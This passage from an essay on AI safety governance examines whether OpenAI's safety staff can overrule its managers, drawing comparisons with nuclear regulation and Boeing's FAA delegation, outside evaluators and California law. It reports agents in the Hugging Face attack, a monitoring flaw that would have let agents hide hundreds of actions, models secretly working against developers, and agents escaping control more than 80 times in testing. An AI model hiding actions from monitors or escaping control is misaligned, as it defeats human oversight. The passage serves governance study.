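The reports do not make clear who decided to cancel the release. An order from the committee over Altman's objections would be strong evidence of separation. If Altman made the decision himself, it would show that he was cautious in this case, but safety staff might still have only the power to advise. The company could also keep using the model internally after cancelling its release, and one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was an unreleased one under test.

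Christiano, who now sits on the committee, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He does not ask outsiders to rely on his presence on the committee. A cancelled launch is behaviour, but it is not yet evidence about who can overrule whom.

### A regulator and its promoter

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors. The conflict between these roles was clearest in the budget. The division that developed new reactors also controlled the money for safety research, and its director, Milton Shaw, favoured his own programme for a new type of reactor. At public hearings in 1972 and 1973, scientists from the commission's own laboratories described doubts about emergency cooling systems. The commission's leaders had played down those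 doubts.

In 1974, Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, giving its licensing work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its development work to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Outsiders could confirm this separation from public documents. Congress gave the regulator its own budget, the Senate confirmed its commissioners, and the regulator published its decisions.

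After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979, a presidential inquiry still found traces of the old promotional attitude in how the new commission regulated. Many of the new commission's staff had come from the old one. The separation was not permanent either. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed a commissioner, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause, although the law allows dismissal only for specific failings.

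Boeing's arrangement resembles an AI company's more closely, because the people who checked the product worked for the firm that sold it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees certify parts of an aircraft on its behalf. From 2009, Boeing's managers, rather than the FAA, chose these employees. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw the roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who worked in the system.

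Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after software that the pilots knew too little about repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. Several delegates, who were Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA, knew this but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegates who answered said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

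The House committee also found cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected. A committee appointed by the Transportation Department was less critical and endorsed delegation, because the FAA could never hire enough experts to do all the work itself. Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve new delegates. Even so, an expert panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing could still retaliate against delegates through their pay and layoff ranking.

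Under Boeing's formal rules, delegates represented the regulator, but the confidential survey gave a more accurate picture. An AI company could commission a similar survey cheaply. Outsiders would learn something from the share of safety staff who feared the consequences of objecting, provided that an outside party asked the questions and published the results.

### Outsiders in the building

AI companies opened up considerably in 2026, though mostly to people they chose.

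| Check | What access it gives | Who pays | What had happened by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with offices, company computers and most internal tools | METR has not taken fees from developers for evaluations | METR had published a report on how AI speeds up Anthropic's research |
| Summer reviews at OpenAI | Six days on the Hugging Face attack, three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring system | No public figures | Both teams had published findings |
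| Four assessors at OpenAI | Selected models, records and employees | OpenAI supplies computing power, with no public figures for fees | OpenAI had signed agreements |
| White House accord | An outside auditor and a board committee at each company | Presumably each company | OpenAI cited its assessors as part of its compliance |
| California | Incident reports, subpoenas and meetings with OpenAI's managers | Taxpayers, with OpenAI covering some expert fees | The state had sued OpenAI |

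Anthropic's arrangement is the most generous. On 15 October it announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have about the same access as its own risk staff. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may say publicly if it thinks a redaction was unjustified.

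Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees may talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague in the same field. This access makes METR the outsider best placed to learn whether safety staff can overrule other staff. Anthropic compares the scheme to banking, where regulators keep resident examiners inside the largest banks. But Anthropic selected METR and could presumably end the arrangement, while a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

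METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, had already worked inside OpenAI that summer. Two METR staff and a Redwood researcher investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they initially got two days on site and eventually six. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they admitted had worse judgement than human researchers. They established how some 1,200 agents had communicated, but they would have needed a different kind of inquiry to work out which managers knew what and who could have stopped the test.

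In a separate pilot from 21 July to 11 August, each organisation sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its own agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a flaw that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public received a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact, and the reviewers could not disclose what it had removed. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws in its live safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

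In September Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers, and Transluce will examine gaps in OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers debug models during training, which makes it partly a supplier.

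All of these tasks concern the models rather than the people who decide what to do about them. The terms also make it hard for assessors to learn about those people in the course of their work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

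*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's publication terms. Apollo can't publish anything it learned in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo may say so. Suppose a safety engineer told Apollo that her manager had overruled her objection to a training run. Apollo could verify the training run from the logs, but probably not the objection, so the public might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

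OpenAI says the programme also supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September. The accord is voluntary and calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. A financial auditor checks whether a company's controls work, including whether the person who approves a payment is different from the person who receives it. A similar audit of safety controls would come closer to testing functional separation than any of the four assessments. OpenAI already has a board committee, so that part of the accord adds little there.

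### What the law can reach

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first US state law to regulate developers of the most advanced models (Jenner & Block, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*). Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. They must also give employees an anonymous way to report dangers, send monthly updates to those who do, and brief officers and directors at least quarterly. This lets employees bypass a hostile manager, but their reports stay inside the company.

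SB 53's special protection against retaliation covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so it protects much of the safety staff. A product engineer who saw her manager ignore the safety staff might have to rely on general whistleblower law. SB 53 also does not require an outside audit, and OpenAI has since asked the governor for one. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027.

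A company also writes its own framework and can leave out its promises about who makes safety decisions. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53, leaves out this responsibility. If managers bypassed the advisory group, they would violate the Preparedness Framework, but the state's penalties apply to violations of the Frontier Governance Framework.

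Courts can reach further. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and the nonprofit that is supposed to oversee it. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he blamed the Hugging Face attack on a company culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory had identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive and that its lack of transparency hides the full extent of the problem.

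No court has ruled on any of this. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. In September, OpenAI had publicly described six cases of misbehaving models under a new voluntary scheme, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. The gap suggests that a company may disclose much more to an official with a subpoena than to the public, though it doesn't prove concealment, because the two counts probably use different definitions.

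If the case goes forward, Bonta's lawyers can demand emails and meeting minutes and question managers under oath. They could learn who knew about the warnings of 27 June and whether anyone objected. A lawsuit is more likely than any other check available in 2026 to produce the records in the first table, but it is slow, starts only after something has gone wrong, and depends on the state being willing to sue.

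### The case against separation

OpenAI's critics underrate Chen's argument for putting safety under research. A safety team that first sees a model when it is finished can only approve it or block a product on which the company has spent heavily. A safety engineer who joins the project early can ask for different training data or an extra monitor while the change is still easy to make. She also hears about problems that nobody would put in a report to another department.

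It is also easy to deny a separate team the resources it needs. OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a safety team that had its own name and leaders, but no product depended on the team's work, and it seems to have lost out to other teams when chips were allocated. Having a safety department may also lead product engineers to treat safety as somebody else's job.

The Boeing case offers evidence for both sides of this argument. The delegates worked closely with the designers and knew about the simulator test, but Boeing paid and managed them. The FAA's engineers were independent of Boeing, but an international panel of regulators found in 2019 that they had not known enough about the software to judge it. Moving the delegates to the FAA would have protected their careers, but they might never have heard about the ten-second reaction time in the simulator test.

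A company could handle the five powers in different ways. Safety engineers could work inside product teams and see everything, while a body outside management controlled their pay and dismissal and heard their appeals. OpenAI's committee could take on that role if the nonprofit used its right to demand staff.

Outsiders would still need evidence to judge whether Glaese's department has gained or lost influence since July. The most useful figures would be how many objections safety staff raised in the year before the merger and the year after, how early they raised them, and how many changed a decision. OpenAI could let an auditor count these without revealing what any of the objections were about. A fall in objections could mean that engineers were fixing problems earlier or that they had stopped complaining, so the auditor would also have to interview the engineers without their managers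 in the room.
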